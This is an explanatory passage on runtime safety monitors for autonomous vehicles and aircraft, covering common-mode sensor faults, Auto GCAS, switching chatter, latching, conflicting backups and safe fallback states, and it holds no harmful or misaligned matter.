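A monitor that sees the world through the same sensors as the primary controller can fail at the same moment. Let p be the rate at which the primary controller makes dangerous plans, and s the share of these plans that come from a fault that also blinds the monitor. If the monitor misses a fraction m of the rest, dangerous plans reach the plant at a rate of

p × (s + (1 − s)m).

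Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan once per 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them. If the planner and monitor never share a fault, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. If 10% of dangerous plans come from faults that also disable the monitor, one gets through about every 92,000 hours, and even a monitor that caught all the others would extend this only to 100,000 hours. A monitor that shares sensors with the planner is still useful, since it reduces the danger ninefold in this example, but an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate its benefit by a factor of 11.

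Auto GCAS has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what the pilot sees. AFRL explains that it relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database. Both still work if the pilot faints or mistakes up for down. The database doesn't show other aircraft, so the developers built a separate system to avoid midair collisions.

A driverless car can't use a stored map to detect a pedestrian. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners, so a monitor could in principle rely on a different sensor from the one that misled the planner. Waymo calls its safety layer independent but doesn't say whether that layer has its own sensors. Even separate sensors might not be enough, because two networks trained on similar recordings can both fail to recognise the same unusual object.

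A monitor that shares every sensor can still catch bad decisions about things the car has detected, as in Waymo's school-bus fault.

### When the switch itself does harm

A safety layer can itself cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS checks that its components are still sending signals and that the values are reasonable. If a supporting component has failed, it doesn't intervene, which is sensible in an F-16 because the pilot is still flying. In a driverless car, turning off the monitor would leave an untrusted controller in charge with nothing checking it, so the car needs a second monitor or a way to stop that doesn't depend on the failed part.

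Rapid switching, or chatter, causes other problems. The backup controller brings the plant back inside the boundary, the primary controller pushes it out again, and the commands jump back and forth. This can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. It can even make a plant unstable when each controller is stable alone. Suppose the plant has two state variables, x and y, and the controllers produce

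Controller 1: x′ = 2y, y′ = 0

Controller 2: x′ = 0, y′ = 2x

On its own, either controller brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the system starts at x = 0, y = 1 and alternates between the controllers at each step, beginning with controller 1, the nonzero variable doubles at every step. Engineers therefore can't prove that a switched system is stable just by proving that each controller is stable on its own.

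The Simplex rule keeps the plant in S however often it switches, because the monitor checks every step. A simpler rule, such as switching when an error is large, doesn't guarantee this. Designers can also latch the switch, so that the backup controller keeps control until the plant meets a release condition. In the example, holding either controller for two steps solves the problem. Auto GCAS uses a latch and keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Filters that adjust the action gradually avoid the jumps but need more computation.

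Backups can also conflict with each other. An aircraft might have one that avoids the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. If both limits are close, the aircraft may have to leave the area to avoid the ground. Developers can keep the backups separate and let the most urgent one act first, which makes each backup easier to verify but leaves a difficult decision to the switch. Alternatively, they can build one integrated system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits. Hobbs and colleagues expect the integrated system to find better solutions, but to cost much more and take much longer to develop.

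### Machines that have no safe stop

The proof for the braking car ends with the car at rest, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Its backup controller needs another state it can maintain, and engineers often choose a circle. An aeroplane flying at speed V and bank angle φ follows a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ). At 100 m/s and 30°, the radius is about 1.8 km, so the backup needs a clear area about 3.5 km across. The guarantee lasts only as long as the fuel, so another controller has to land the aeroplane before the fuel runs out.

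As a backup for a spacecraft approaching a satellite, Hobbs and colleagues use orbits that circle the satellite without any thrust. In their model, each orbit is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, so a spacecraft that must stay at least 500 m away can use one that is 1 km wide and 2 km long. Even a slight disturbance moves the spacecraft off such an orbit, so the backup also needs a controller that brings it back.

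Even a car doesn't always have a safe place to stop. A car that brakes to a halt in a fast freeway lane may provably avoid stationary obstacles, but the driver behind may hit it. A backup that steers to the shoulder is safer there, but to prove that it works, engineers would need to bound how the surrounding traffic moves while the car changes lanes.
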